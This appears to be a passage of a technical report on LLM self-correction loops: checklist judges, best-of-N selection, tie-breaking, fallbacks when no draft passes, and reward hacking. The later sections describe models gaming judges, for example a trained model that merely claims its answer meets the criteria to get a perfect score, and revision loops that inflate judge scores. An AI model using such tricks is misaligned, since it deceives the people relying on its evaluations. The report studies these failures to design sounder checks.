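| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One draft, unchecked | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote among ten drafts | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Best method that only reads the drafts | 49.5 | 51.3 |
| Checker with files and tools but no special instructions | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, choosing a draft | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness, choosing and revising | 53.4 | 56.1 |

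Giving the judge access to the evidence produced about half of the gain from choosing a draft, which was no better than the best method that only read the drafts. The rest came from the system's procedure and its list of specific checks, such as whether a growth rate covers the years in its label. A developer who only gives the judge a search tool may therefore see little benefit.

Even with evidence, the checker missed many errors that the drafts shared. In about 70% of the shared errors it missed on one benchmark, it had confirmed a correct intermediate result when the mistake was in a later step. Zhang and colleagues had the system learn new checks from its failures. On two benchmarks, it separately learned the rule that recalculating a figure and getting the same answer as the drafts doesn't confirm the figure.

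The evidence for fresh contexts is weaker. Putting VeriHarness's two investigations into one context lowered the score by 0.8 points. The corrected version of *Cross-Context Review*, Song's earlier paper on the same 30 pieces of work, compares Claude's reviews under different conditions. The F1 column combines the other two.

| Review by Claude | F1 | Comments that matched a planted error | Planted errors found |
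|---|---|---|---|
| New session, work only | 28.6% | 31.5% | 27.1% |
| Same session, first review | 27.1% | 26.2% | 28.3% |
| New session, work and original request | 23.8% | 27.4% | 21.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% | 21.0% | 22.7% |

The new session beat a second review in the old one, but its lead over a single review in the old session was not statistically significant. The results come from the same unverified records as the later study, so they only weakly support using a new session, though doing so takes little effort.

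Repeating a review in the same conversation has the least support. When Claude was told to look for anything it had missed, its second list contained more false alarms and fewer of the planted errors than its first. Repeating the review in a new session does help, and it found eight extra errors in Song's later study. Developers can use Han's two-verdict test to judge whether to expect more from a third review.

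## Choosing the draft with the fewest violations

Adding checks makes it more likely that every draft fails at least one. When that happens, least-violating selection returns the draft with the fewest violations. This is a form of best-of-N selection, in which a program collects N drafts, scores each one and returns the one with the best score.

If any draft passes, choosing the draft with the fewest violations returns a passing one, because a passing draft has zero violations. A loop that stops at the first passing draft does the same. Writing all N drafts before choosing takes more computation, but it lets the program pick the best of several that pass.

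The rules differ most when every draft fails. Returning the last draft ignores the checker's reports on the earlier ones, and returning nothing discards drafts that may need only a small correction. Choosing the draft with the fewest violations uses reports the loop already has, so it needs no extra calls.

### Five failed drafts

Suppose the shop's list for the heater notice now has six requirements: at most 100 words, no "guaranteed", the safety warning, no unsupported claims, the wattage and the cable length. The developer treats the warning and the ban on unsupported claims as mandatory. In the weighted count, a missing warning costs 5, an unsupported claim 3 and anything else 1. A judge also rates how well each notice reads, from 0 to 100. All five drafts in this invented example fail:

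| | Violations | Count | Weighted count | Mandatory requirements violated | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft 1 | no warning | 1 | 5 | 1 | 70 |
| Draft 2 | unsupported claim | 1 | 3 | 1 | 80 |
| Draft 3 | too long, "guaranteed" | 2 | 2 | 0 | 60 |
| Draft 4 | too long, no wattage, no cable length | 3 | 3 | 0 | 85 |
| Draft 5 | no warning, unsupported claim | 2 | 8 | 2 | 75 |

Each draft wins under some rule:

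| Rule | Returned |
|---|---|
| Lowest count, with ties going to the earlier draft | Draft 1 |
| Lowest count, with ties going to the more readable draft | Draft 2 |
| Lowest weighted count | Draft 3 |
| Fewest mandatory violations, then readability | Draft 4 |
| Last draft | Draft 5 |
| First draft that passes, otherwise nothing | Nothing |

The plain count gives the shop either a notice with no safety warning or one with an invented claim. The ordered rule avoids both problems but returns a notice without the wattage or the cable length, because it leaves out the other four requirements. If the developer added a count of violations of those four before the readability comparison, the rule would return draft 3.

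### Weights, ordered rules and ties

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (not the group behind VeriHarness), describe the usual way to score an answer against a weighted checklist. If all the weights are positive, their formula amounts to

$$r = 1-\frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $v_k$ marks a violation and $w_k$ is its weight, as before. The highest score therefore goes to the draft with the lowest weighted violation count. Weights allow many small faults to outweigh a large one. On a longer checklist, a notice with six trivial faults would lose to one that only lacked the safety warning.

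An ordered rule prevents this. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, divide a checklist into hard rules, which an answer either meets or doesn't, and principles, which a judge scores from 0 to 100. Their system, ReVeR, combines them as

$$S=h+\frac{\bar q}{101},$$

where $h$ is the number of hard rules that the answer meets and $\bar q$ is its average score on the principles. The second part is always less than 1, so no amount of quality can make up for a broken hard rule. With readability as the only principle, draft 4 scores $2+85/101=2.84$. Draft 1 scores 1.69, and even perfect readability would raise it only to 1.99.

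The formula still weights all hard rules equally, so a missing warning counts as much as an invented claim. One mistake by the judge on a hard rule also outweighs any difference in quality, so a developer should be careful about making a requirement a hard rule if the judge often gets it wrong.

Ties are common when a judge only answers yes or no. Zhang and colleagues had small models write eight answers to each medical or scientific question, and a judge checked each answer against a weighted checklist. Depending on the models and the subject, between 26.3% and 38.0% of pairs of answers had the same score. For one combination of models and subject, having the judge check the whole list in a single call instead of line by line raised the share of ties from 26.3% to 63.6%.

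Replacing yes or no with a rating from 0 to 10 reduced ties in all eight combinations that Zhang and colleagues tested. But a finer scale can separate two drafts and still rank the worse one first. The ratings weren't consistently more accurate than the yes-or-no verdicts, and the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, was less accurate with ratings in all four of its combinations.

Liu and Wang trained their checklist writer to produce lists that separated good answers from bad ones. It then wrote more principles and fewer hard rules, and ties on a set of chat requests fell from 3.5% to 0.9% of pairs. Accuracy hardly changed, because the judge was less reliable on pairs that the principles decided. A quality score is a reasonable way to break a tie, but it deserves less trust than a difference in hard-rule violations.

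### How checker errors change the ranking

Checker errors shrink the reported gap in violations between two drafts, as the formula for the reported count implies. If the checker flags a real violation with probability $t$ and wrongly flags a satisfied requirement with probability $f$, the average reported gap is $t-f$ times the real one.

Suppose a checker flags each violated requirement with probability $t=0.7$ and each satisfied one with probability $f=0.1$. With ten requirements, it reports an average of $0.7\times1+0.1\times9=1.6$ violations for a draft with one violation and $0.7\times3+0.1\times7=2.8$ for a draft with three. The average reported gap is 1.2, compared with a real gap of 2.

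Chance can easily reverse a gap of that size. If the checker's errors are independent, the gap has a standard deviation of about 1.5. The probability that the worse draft has the lower reported count is

$$\sum_k P(Y=k)\,P(X>k),$$

where $X$ is the reported count for the better draft and $Y$ the count for the worse one. This comes to 12.6%, and the two counts are equal another 18.6% of the time. If the program breaks ties at random, it returns the worse draft in 21.9% of cases.

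The next table repeats the calculation with two pairs of error rates from earlier in this report, one for Claude Haiku 4.5 on science answers and one for a typical judge of feedback on students' programs. The last column gives the average number of real violations in the returned draft, which would be 2 for a draft chosen at random.

| $t$ and $f$ | Better draft has the lower count | Tie | Worse draft has the lower count | Violations in the returned draft |
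|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.896 and 0.001 (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 97.1% | 2.8% | 0.1% | 1.03 |
| 0.7 and 0.1 (invented) | 68.8% | 18.6% | 12.6% | 1.44 |
| 0.25 and 0.04 (typical feedback judge) | 46.2% | 33.7% | 20.2% | 1.74 |

Even the weak judge in the last row does better than chance, so a checker can be too unreliable to certify a draft and still help choose between two. The calculation assumes that the checker is equally likely to miss any violation. If the generator tends to make errors that the checker can't detect, a draft full of them may have the lowest violation count.

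The expected gap also depends on how different the drafts are. With the invented checker, the average reported counts for two drafts that differ by one violation would be only 0.6 apart. Selection therefore helps least when the drafts are nearly alike.

### Four meanings of reliability

Claims that selection makes a loop more reliable can refer to four different things:

- **Average compliance:** the share of requirements that the returned texts meet.
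- **Full compliance:** the share of returned texts that meet every requirement.
- **Rare severe failures:** how often a returned text contains a violation that could do serious harm.
- **Overall quality:** how good the text is, including anything the checklist leaves out.

Average compliance, the share of requirements met, can differ from full compliance, the share of texts that meet every requirement. If ten texts each violate one of ten requirements, average compliance is 90% and full compliance is zero. If nine texts are perfect and the tenth violates everything, both are 90%. In the heater example, choosing the draft with the fewest violations gives a notice that meets five of six requirements, the most of any draft, but lacks a safety warning.

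Most experiments on selection measure average compliance or overall quality, and a few measure full compliance or combine it with average compliance. None of the experiments described here measures rare severe failures, and most are too small to do so. IBM's experiment used 538 requests. Even if none produced a severe failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.56% at 95% confidence, or 56 dangerous notices in every 10,000.

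### Choosing among five rewrites

In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025), Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy of IBM tested selection on requests with up to ten instructions each. They took 538 questions from IFEval, a standard test of instruction following, and replaced each question's original instructions with ten new ones, such as a minimum number of words, a banned word or a required format. A program can check every instruction exactly, and the researchers excluded combinations of instructions that contradicted each other.

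A model answered each question and then rewrote its answer five times. The rewriting prompt asked it to follow all the instructions, change only what was necessary and keep whatever was already right. The same model then estimated the share of instructions that each rewrite followed, and the program returned the rewrite with the highest estimate. For comparison, the researchers also used the exact checkers to select a rewrite.

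With ten instructions, Llama 3.3 70B gave these results:

| Returned text | Share of instructions followed |
|---|---|
| Original answer | 0.66 |
| Rewrite chosen by the judge | 0.70 |
| Rewrite chosen by exact checkers | 0.75 |

Choosing with the judge achieved just under half of the improvement that the best choices from the same five rewrites would have given. Elder and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the judge's mistakes, since its verdicts were only 73% accurate. For comparison, a checker that marked every instruction as followed would have been right about 66% of the time on the original answers.

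These figures are for average compliance. If each instruction had the same independent chance of being followed, a text would follow all ten about 6% of the time at 0.75 and 3% at 0.70. Failures tend to cluster, so the real rates of full compliance are probably higher, but most of the returned texts would still have failed a check that required all ten.

The gains were smaller for Llama with two instructions. Its original answers already followed 88% of them, and exact selection added 2 points. The largest gain with two instructions was 7 points, for Mixtral 8x22B. All five models date from 2023 or 2024, so current models would start from a higher rate and might gain less.

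Elder and colleagues also compared other ways of using the computation, with ten instructions and the same Llama model. Writing five new answers from scratch took slightly less computation than rewriting the first answer five times, but improved compliance less. A single repair based on a list of violated instructions used the least computation, and it also improved compliance less than choosing among rewrites. Adding explanations of the violations to that repair prompt slightly reduced the improvement. The researchers suggest that the explanations distracted the model. With a judge this inaccurate, some explanations would also have described faults that weren't there.

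Another method had the model fix each violation in a separate rewrite and then merge the results. It used much more computation for a small improvement, less than the improvement from choosing among complete rewrites.

A text can satisfy instructions about length and wording without answering the question. The researchers used Llama to check whether each answer was still related to the question, and found at most seven more failures (1.3%) after rewriting. This is a weak test of quality, since a vague or wrong answer can still be on topic.

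Some of the remaining violations came from instructions that were hard to combine, such as writing 300 words and never repeating a word. To measure such conflicts, Elder and colleagues had the model answer each question with only two of its instructions at a time and counted the answers that broke at least one. Requests with higher conflict scores tended to have lower compliance after selection, with a correlation of −0.79 for two instructions and −0.37 for ten. A developer can run this test before adding a requirement. If almost no draft meets two requirements together, better selection won't help much, and one of them should probably change.

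### Choosing among sixteen new drafts

Liu and Wang tested selection without rewriting. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, wrote sixteen answers to each request in two instruction-following tests, IFEval and MulDimIF. ReVeR wrote a checklist from the request alone, scored each answer separately and returned the one with the highest score. The table gives the results. Three of its rows are calculated from the differences that Liu and Wang report.

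| Returned answer | IFEval | MulDimIF |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no selection | 75.3 | 49.2 |
| Best of 16, strongest competing judge | 81.4 | 55.2 |
| Best of 16, ReVeR | 85.1 | 60.3 |
| Best of 16, exact checkers | 89.9 | 69.5 |

Exact selection gained 14.6 points on IFEval and 20.3 on MulDimIF, so the small model had often written a much better answer among the sixteen. ReVeR achieved 67% and 55% of those gains, while the strongest competitor achieved 41% and 30%. ReVeR did better with four answers to choose from than any competing judge did with sixteen.

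ReVeR's judge is a small model, with 4 billion parameters, but it can write and run short programs. In one of the paper's examples, a request for advice on choosing a college required the answer to use the letter "p" at least fifteen times. One answer had sixteen and the other thirteen, and neither recommended a college. ReVeR counted the letters with a program and chose the right answer in all six runs. A competing judge that only read the text chose the wrong one every time.

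The IFEval figure averages four accuracy scores, so it combines average compliance with full compliance. It doesn't measure whether the chosen answers were better in other ways.

Language models were used to turn requests into checklists before ReVeR. In *TICKing All the Boxes* (2024), usually called TICK, Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues prompted a language model to write a checklist for each instruction, and reported that these checklists improved both the evaluation and the generation of answers. Liu and Wang added a model trained to write the checklists, a judge with a code interpreter and the ordered score.

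Selection can only return a draft the generator has already written, whereas revision can produce a better one. *RubricRefine* (LeVine, Evers and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on tasks in which a model writes a program that calls several tools. The program could run only once, so all checking had to happen beforehand. Each of seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged its own programs. The table shows the average share of tasks solved.

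| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One program, unchecked | 62% |
| Best of five, chosen by the model's own rating | 62% |
| Best of five, scored with a general checklist | 68% |
| Best of five, scored with a checklist for the task | 69% |
| Up to five rounds, revised with a checklist for the task | 86% |

The revision loop in the last row stops when a program gets the top score of 10 or when further rounds no longer help. If no program scores 10, the loop falls back on selection and runs the one with the best score. Most of the gain came from the first revision, and about 90% of tasks reached the top score within two rounds.

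The comparison also shows that selection demands more of a judge than revision does. A judge choosing among five programs has to rank them correctly even if all of them are flawed, while a judge in the revision loop needs to describe faults usefully and recognise a finished program.

Gemma 4 26B was better at scoring its revised programs than at scoring new ones. The chance that it scored a correct program above an incorrect one, counting ties as half, was 79.5% for revised programs and 70.0% for new ones. When it gave a revised program the top score, the program was correct 87% of the time. Using a checklist to choose among five new programs gave no improvement over generating a single program.

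These results depend on a good checklist. When LeVine and colleagues deliberately put wrong parameter names into the tools' documentation, the loop rewrote correct calls to match those names, and GPT-4o solved fewer tasks than it did without checking.

### When the judge gives several drafts the same score

A judge can agree well with people in general and still be poor at choosing among answers to one request. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this on 5,000 requests from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. Each request had four answers from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the program returned the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random. Landesberg measured how much of the possible improvement this achieved:

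$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{quality of the judge's choices}-\text{quality of random choices}}{\text{quality of the best answers}-\text{quality of random choices}}.$$

The judge recovered 21.0% of the available gain and picked the best answer for 31.6% of requests, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing. Among answers to the same request, its scores had a correlation of only 0.27 with the reference scores. The correlation over all answers was 0.47, which many developers would consider acceptable, but most of that agreement reflected which requests had good answers overall.

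Ties were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values on the scale of 0 to 100, and it gave equal scores to 67% of pairs of answers to the same request. The reference scores were equal for only 16% of pairs. In Landesberg's example, four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives them all the same score, the expected quality of the chosen answer is about 0.74, compared with 0.90 for the best answer.

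When Landesberg asked GPT-5 to compare two answers directly, it did much better than when it scored them separately. It declared a tie in only 3.9% of cases. Where the separate scores had tied but the reference had a preference, the direct comparison picked the right answer 78.5% of the time. However, direct comparison did worse in two smaller tests with four answers, where the judge compared every possible pair:

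| Test | Judge | Gain recovered with separate scores | Gain recovered with direct comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers, 7,000 pairs | GPT-5 | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| Four answers, 100 requests | GPT-4.1 mini | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Four answers, 40 requests | GPT-5 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The comparisons in the four-answer tests also used more than twice as many tokens. The two-answer test included 500 easy pairs, in which one answer was deliberately bad, and these raised the recovery rates. GPT-5's recovery rates with separate scores range from 21% to 80%, so a developer can't assume that a rate measured on one set of requests will hold for another.

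The share of the gain recovered also depends on the judge. On a sample of about 500 requests, GPT-5.2 recovered 69.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 47.7% and Llama 3.3 70B 18.6%. Each judge's correlation with the reference was lower among answers to the same request than over all answers.

The main test compared answers from different models or with different prompts, whereas a self-correction loop usually chooses among drafts from one model. Landesberg tested this second case on 24 requests, with GPT-4.1 mini judging four answers from Llama 3.3 70B. The judge's choices recovered only 2.2% of the gain. That figure is very uncertain because the test was so small, but drafts from one model are probably harder to tell apart.

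Averaging several scores for each answer also reduces ties. In a set of 500 requests, ties for first place fell from 99% of requests with one score per answer to 29% with five, but the accuracy of the choice rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring only the two leading answers achieved most of that improvement with 7.7 calls per request instead of 20.

*Time to REFLECT* found that judges of research agents were worse at picking a sound piece of work from among four to seven flawed versions than at comparing it with one flawed version at a time. The difference was smaller when they judged only the final report instead of every step the agent had taken. With more candidates, the judge has more chances to overrate a bad one.

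Larger sets of drafts can still be worthwhile if the judge has good information. Zhang and colleagues had two small models write up to 40 answers to medical and scientific questions, and a judge chose one using a checklist written for the question. On average, the chosen answer scored 7.8 points higher than a single answer with four answers to choose from, and 17.2 points higher with 40. The generator did not have the checklist, but another model used it to grade the chosen answer, so part of the gain came from the judge and grader using the same checklist. When two answers tied for the top score, the program returned the earlier one.

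### When no draft passes

No published experiment appears to compare returning the draft with the fewest violations, returning the last draft and returning no answer on the same failed requests. The evidence for each fallback comes from separate studies, many of them on other kinds of tasks.

Several studies suggest that the last attempt is often not the best. In *RSIBench-Data*, a 2026 test of AI agents that repeatedly improved a model's training data, 23 runs continued after reaching their best score. The final attempt scored below that peak in 18 of them and matched it in the other five. In *CC-GSEO-Bench* (2025), a model choosing among ten successive revisions of a text picked the fifth most often.

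*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) compared a best-scoring draft with last drafts more directly. For each problem, a model wrote and revised proofs in 32 separate runs. The proof that the model itself scored highest was much better than the average final proof. But that proof was the best of all 32 runs, so most of the difference could come from having more proofs to choose from.

The ranking example gives a rough idea of what a fair comparison might show. Suppose both drafts fail the invented checker, with $t=0.7$ and $f=0.1$, and either is equally likely to be the last. Returning the last draft gives 2 real violations on average, and returning the one with the lower count gives 1.47. The two rules would give the same average if the checker couldn't distinguish the drafts.

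Some systems keep the first draft unless there is good evidence for replacing it. *ORSMT* (2026), which repairs mathematical models of optimisation problems, keeps the original if no repair passes all its formal checks. *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) falls back on the initial draft when it revises an answer, and on the most common answer when it chooses among separate solutions.

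The system in *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) returns a revision only if it beats the original's score by a set margin. In the ranking example, a program might require the revision to have at least two fewer reported violations. This would lower the chance of returning the revision from 12.6% to 3.7% if it were the worse draft, and from 68.8% to 42.6% if it were the better one. A margin therefore suits tasks where replacing a good draft with a worse one is worse than missing an improvement.

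Returning nothing makes sense if a bad answer is worse than no answer. Rho and Lee (2025) point out in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* that best-of-N selection always picks a draft, even if every draft is unacceptable. A larger N can make this worse when good drafts are rare, because the highest-scoring draft may be the bad one that the judge overrates most. If 10% of bad drafts score above the cut-off for acceptance, the highest-scoring of 16 bad drafts will do so 81% of the time.

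Rho and Lee therefore raise the cut-off as the number of drafts grows. To keep the chance of a wrong acceptance at 10% with 16 bad drafts, only about one bad draft in 150 may score above the cut-off. If no draft scores that high, the program can return nothing or pass the request to a person.

They tested this with a very small model that was supposed to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier decided which continuations were acceptable. Choosing the best of 32 drafts instead of writing one raised the number of wrongly accepted continuations from 104 to 210 over 1,000 prompts, although average quality also rose. With the higher cut-offs, applied after 16 drafts and again after 32, the number fell to 63.

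Those counts don't fit the paper's other figures. If 88.0% of acceptances were correct with the ordinary best of 32, as the paper reports, 210 wrong ones would imply 1,750 acceptances from 1,000 prompts. The false acceptance rates that Rho and Lee report fall from 54.1% to 15.8%, a similar improvement of about 70%. The experiment covers one easily measured property and uses simulated human preferences, so it is better evidence for the principle than for the size of the effect.

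Returning nothing also has a drawback. Iyengar found that a filter on software fixes discarded so many correct ones that fewer faults were solved. A developer can combine the fallbacks by having the program return the least-violating draft only if it meets every mandatory requirement, and raise an error otherwise. In the five-draft example, the program would discard drafts 1, 2 and 5, return draft 3, and report that it is too long and contains "guaranteed", two faults that someone at the shop could correct in a minute.

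## When a lower violation count means a worse text

Returning the draft with the fewest reported violations makes sense only if a lower count usually means a better text. This assumption can fail if the checker misses violations, or if the list of requirements leaves out something important, even when the checker judges every listed requirement correctly.

Suppose the shop also requires the notice to explain where to put the heater. One draft has instructions to stand it upright, a metre from curtains and furniture, but is three words too long. Another contains only the safety warning and the sentence "This notice gives full placement advice and meets all safety requirements." If a careless judge accepts that sentence as placement advice, it reports no violations for this draft and one for the useful draft.

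The other failure can happen with a perfect checker. The shop's original list had four requirements: the word limit, the banned word, the warning and no unsupported claims. The text "Do not cover this heater. Please see the enclosed sheet for details" meets all four, but it's useless as a notice, much like the answer that passed ReVeR's letter count without recommending a college.

Researchers call both failures reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. They need separate fixes, a better checker for the first and a better list for the second.

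### Why more drafts can make the choice worse

A draft may have the fewest reported violations because it has fewer faults, because the checker missed some of them, or both. Generating more drafts increases the chance of getting a better draft, but also of getting one whose faults the checker misses.

In an invented example, 38% of drafts are good but have one small reported violation, and 60% are poor and have three. The remaining 2% are useless, but the checker reports no violations in them. If the program writes $N$ drafts, it returns a good one only if at least one is good and none are useless, which has probability $0.98^N-0.6^N$.

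| Drafts written | Good draft returned | Poor draft returned | Useless draft returned | Average reported violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 60% | 2% | 2.18 |
| 5 | 83% | 8% | 10% | 1.06 |
| 7 | 84% | 3% | 13% | 0.92 |
| 16 | 72% | under 0.1% | 28% | 0.72 |
| 64 | 27% | almost 0% | 73% | 0.27 |

The reported count keeps falling, but the texts get worse after seven drafts. The example is extreme because no good draft gets a perfect report. If 18% of drafts were good and had no reported violations, the share of useless texts would level off at 10%, the error rate that the retry formula gives for accepted drafts.

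Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in best-of-N selection. They used a large scoring model in place of human preferences and trained smaller models to imitate its scores. As the number of answers a small model chose from increased, the large model's score for the chosen answer first rose and then fell.

They fitted the true improvement with

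$$R=d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad d=\sqrt{\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}},$$

where $d$ measures how far selection moves the output away from the generator's ordinary drafts, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the scoring model. The improvement peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. They chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers and then tested it with up to 60,000.

Random scoring errors alone wouldn't cause the fall. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve, the expected true advantage of a draft is its apparent advantage multiplied by

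$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

With equal variances, a draft that scores ten points above average is on average only five points better. The chosen draft is therefore worse than its score suggests, but a higher score still means a better draft on average. Quality falls only if some bad drafts get unusually high scores, as the useless notices did in the example.

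Large increases in the scoring model's training data bring only modest gains. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the largest achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of human comparisons used to train the scoring model. By that rule, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise the largest achievable improvement by only about 40%.

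### Finding the failure before using the checker

A checker's average accuracy over all drafts can hide this problem, because selection returns only drafts that the checker ranks near the top. With five drafts, half of the selected drafts come from the top 13% of what the generator would write, as ranked by the checker. With 64, half come from the top 1%. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore examined whether the highest-scoring answers were better than average.

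Their method needs one batch of drafts whose correctness is known. Suppose a request has five drafts, ranked by the checker from worst to best, and only the third and fourth are correct. A random draft is correct 40% of the time. In five of the ten possible pairs, the higher-ranked draft is correct, so best-of-2 succeeds 50% of the time. The same counting gives 40% for three drafts, 20% for four and zero for five. A developer can repeat this over many requests to find the best number of drafts, up to the size of the batch.

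Gui and colleagues applied this to public data with 32 answers per question, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and short Python programs. Thirteen trained scoring models ranked the answers, which made 65 combinations of task and scoring model. In six combinations, all in programming, the four top-ranked answers were correct less often than the average answer.

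| Scoring model, on programming | Best number of drafts | Loss of correctness at 32 drafts, compared with the best number |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 7.6 points |
| Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 points |

For the last three, choosing between even two programs was worse than taking one at random.

The researchers then used half of the questions to decide whether to limit the number of drafts, and the other half to test that decision. Compared with always using 32 drafts, the limits raised correctness by 9.2 percentage points in the six bad combinations and by 0.85 points across all 65. Their measure of the top answers ranked a case that benefited from a limit above one that didn't 98.3% of the time. The scoring model's ordinary accuracy at ranking answers did so 97.2% of the time, a difference within the margin of error,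 so a developer with labelled drafts can start with that simpler measure.

These results suggest that the failure is uncommon with 32 drafts or fewer. They come from trained models that give each answer one overall score, so the rate for violation counts could differ.

### Revising essays to please a judge

A revision loop can also favour drafts with faults that the judge misses, because each new draft responds to the judge's comments. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He et al., 2024) tested this on 23 college application essays. In each of five rounds, one copy of GPT-3.5 scored the essay and suggested changes, and a second copy rewrote it. Three people scored every version without seeing the others.

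The judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. A copy of the same judge that saw only one essay at a time stayed close to the human scores, so something in the loop inflated the judge's scores. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was statistically significant only when the judge and the writer had seen the same number of earlier rounds.

Grammar and punctuation were the only areas where the human raters and the judge both found lasting improvement. With GPT-4 in both roles, the judge's scores were still too high, but the human raters' scores rose in the later rounds. Both models are old, so the experiment is better evidence for scoring final drafts in a fresh context than for how often current models fail this way.

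### Models trained on checklist scores

A model trained to satisfy a checklist can learn to describe the required content and claim that it meets the criteria, instead of producing that content. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from small models trained on scientific questions, with a judge's checklist score as the reward. One task asked for a derivation in statistical physics. One model only described the derivation, adding that it was at least 7,000 words long and met the criteria, and got a perfect score of 1.000. Another model gave actual formulas and got 0.648.

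After 600 training steps, a search for phrases of this kind flagged 75.2% of the first model's answers. When the researchers told the same judge to give no credit for such claims and rescore the flagged answers, the model's average fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

A stronger judge reduces this problem. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at checklist items that the judge used in training newly marked as satisfied. With GPT-4o mini as that judge, the share of these items that three stronger judges all rejected rose from 39% to 65% during medical training. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

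But a strong judge can't make up for an incomplete checklist. The trained model described earlier, which judges preferred only when they used the checklist, had learned from GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts. It won on 85.8% of medical questions with the checklist and lost on 78.4% without it. The three stronger judges' average ratings without the checklist, on a scale from 1 to 7, show the size of each change:

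| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual accuracy | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Items that give points for including something made up 90.2% of the checklists' weight, and the answers became nearly three times as long. However, judges working without a checklist were explicitly told to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with errors, which probably widened the gap. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions with a more balanced checklist, the overall rating fell by only 0.24, and the judges preferred the original model in 57% of the cases with a clear majority.

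*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests another explanation, that adding up checklist items lets trivial ones make up for failing a crucial one. Training a small model on medical checklists raised its checklist score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, written by doctors and kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

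Shortening the answers by 42% barely changed the second score, which was 27.1. When the same items were grouped, and a group counted only if every item in it was satisfied, the score rose to 34.9. This recovered only about a third of the loss, but it supports the earlier argument for mandatory requirements.

One of the paper's tests involves no training, so it is more relevant to a selection loop. The researchers edited 300 of the original model's medical answers and scored them again. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A program choosing by that score would tend to choose an answer with both edits over the original.

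The other training results show how a score can mislead but don't measure how often this happens in a loop, because training optimizes for the score much more strongly. The run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* scored about 150,000 answers and adjusted the model after every batch, so a trick that raised the score became more common. Choosing among drafts doesn't change the model, so if one draft in 1,000 falsely claimed to meet its requirements, a set of five would contain such a draft only about 0.5% of the time.

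### When checklist training improved the answers

Training on checklists doesn't always make answers worse. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) used them to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and its scores rose on all five tests:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, average of four scores | 77.3 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench, requirements met | 78.1 | 84.1 |
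| FollowBench, answers meeting all requirements | 71.4 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard, wins against GPT-4 | 51.3 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval, wins against GPT-4 | 33.5 | 36.2 |

The first three tests measure compliance with instructions, which is close to what the checklists reward. The last two compare whole answers, so gains there are better evidence of general improvement. A trained scoring model produced larger gains on those two but lowered results on IFEval and FollowBench.

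Several differences could explain why this training worked. A language model wrote each checklist after looking at answers of varying quality and listing the ways they could fail. When the checklists came from the instructions alone, the gains on IFEval and FollowBench mostly disappeared. The judge scored every item 25 times and averaged the results, and programs also checked some items. The model also learned from a fixed set of answer pairs written before training, so it could not test new ways of exploiting the judge.

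The effect of a checklist also depends on the task. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the same kind of summed checklist that made medical answers worse improved writing by 16 points on a comparable measure. The paper does not establish why.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The easiest way to guard against drafts that claim to meet the requirements is to make the judge give evidence. Wang and colleagues had a second judge quote the passage that satisfied each content requirement, then checked that the quotation was really in the answer. This shows that the content is present, but not that it is true. When they rescored answers with a simple warning, the average for a model that rarely made such claims fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, which suggests that honest answers lose little.

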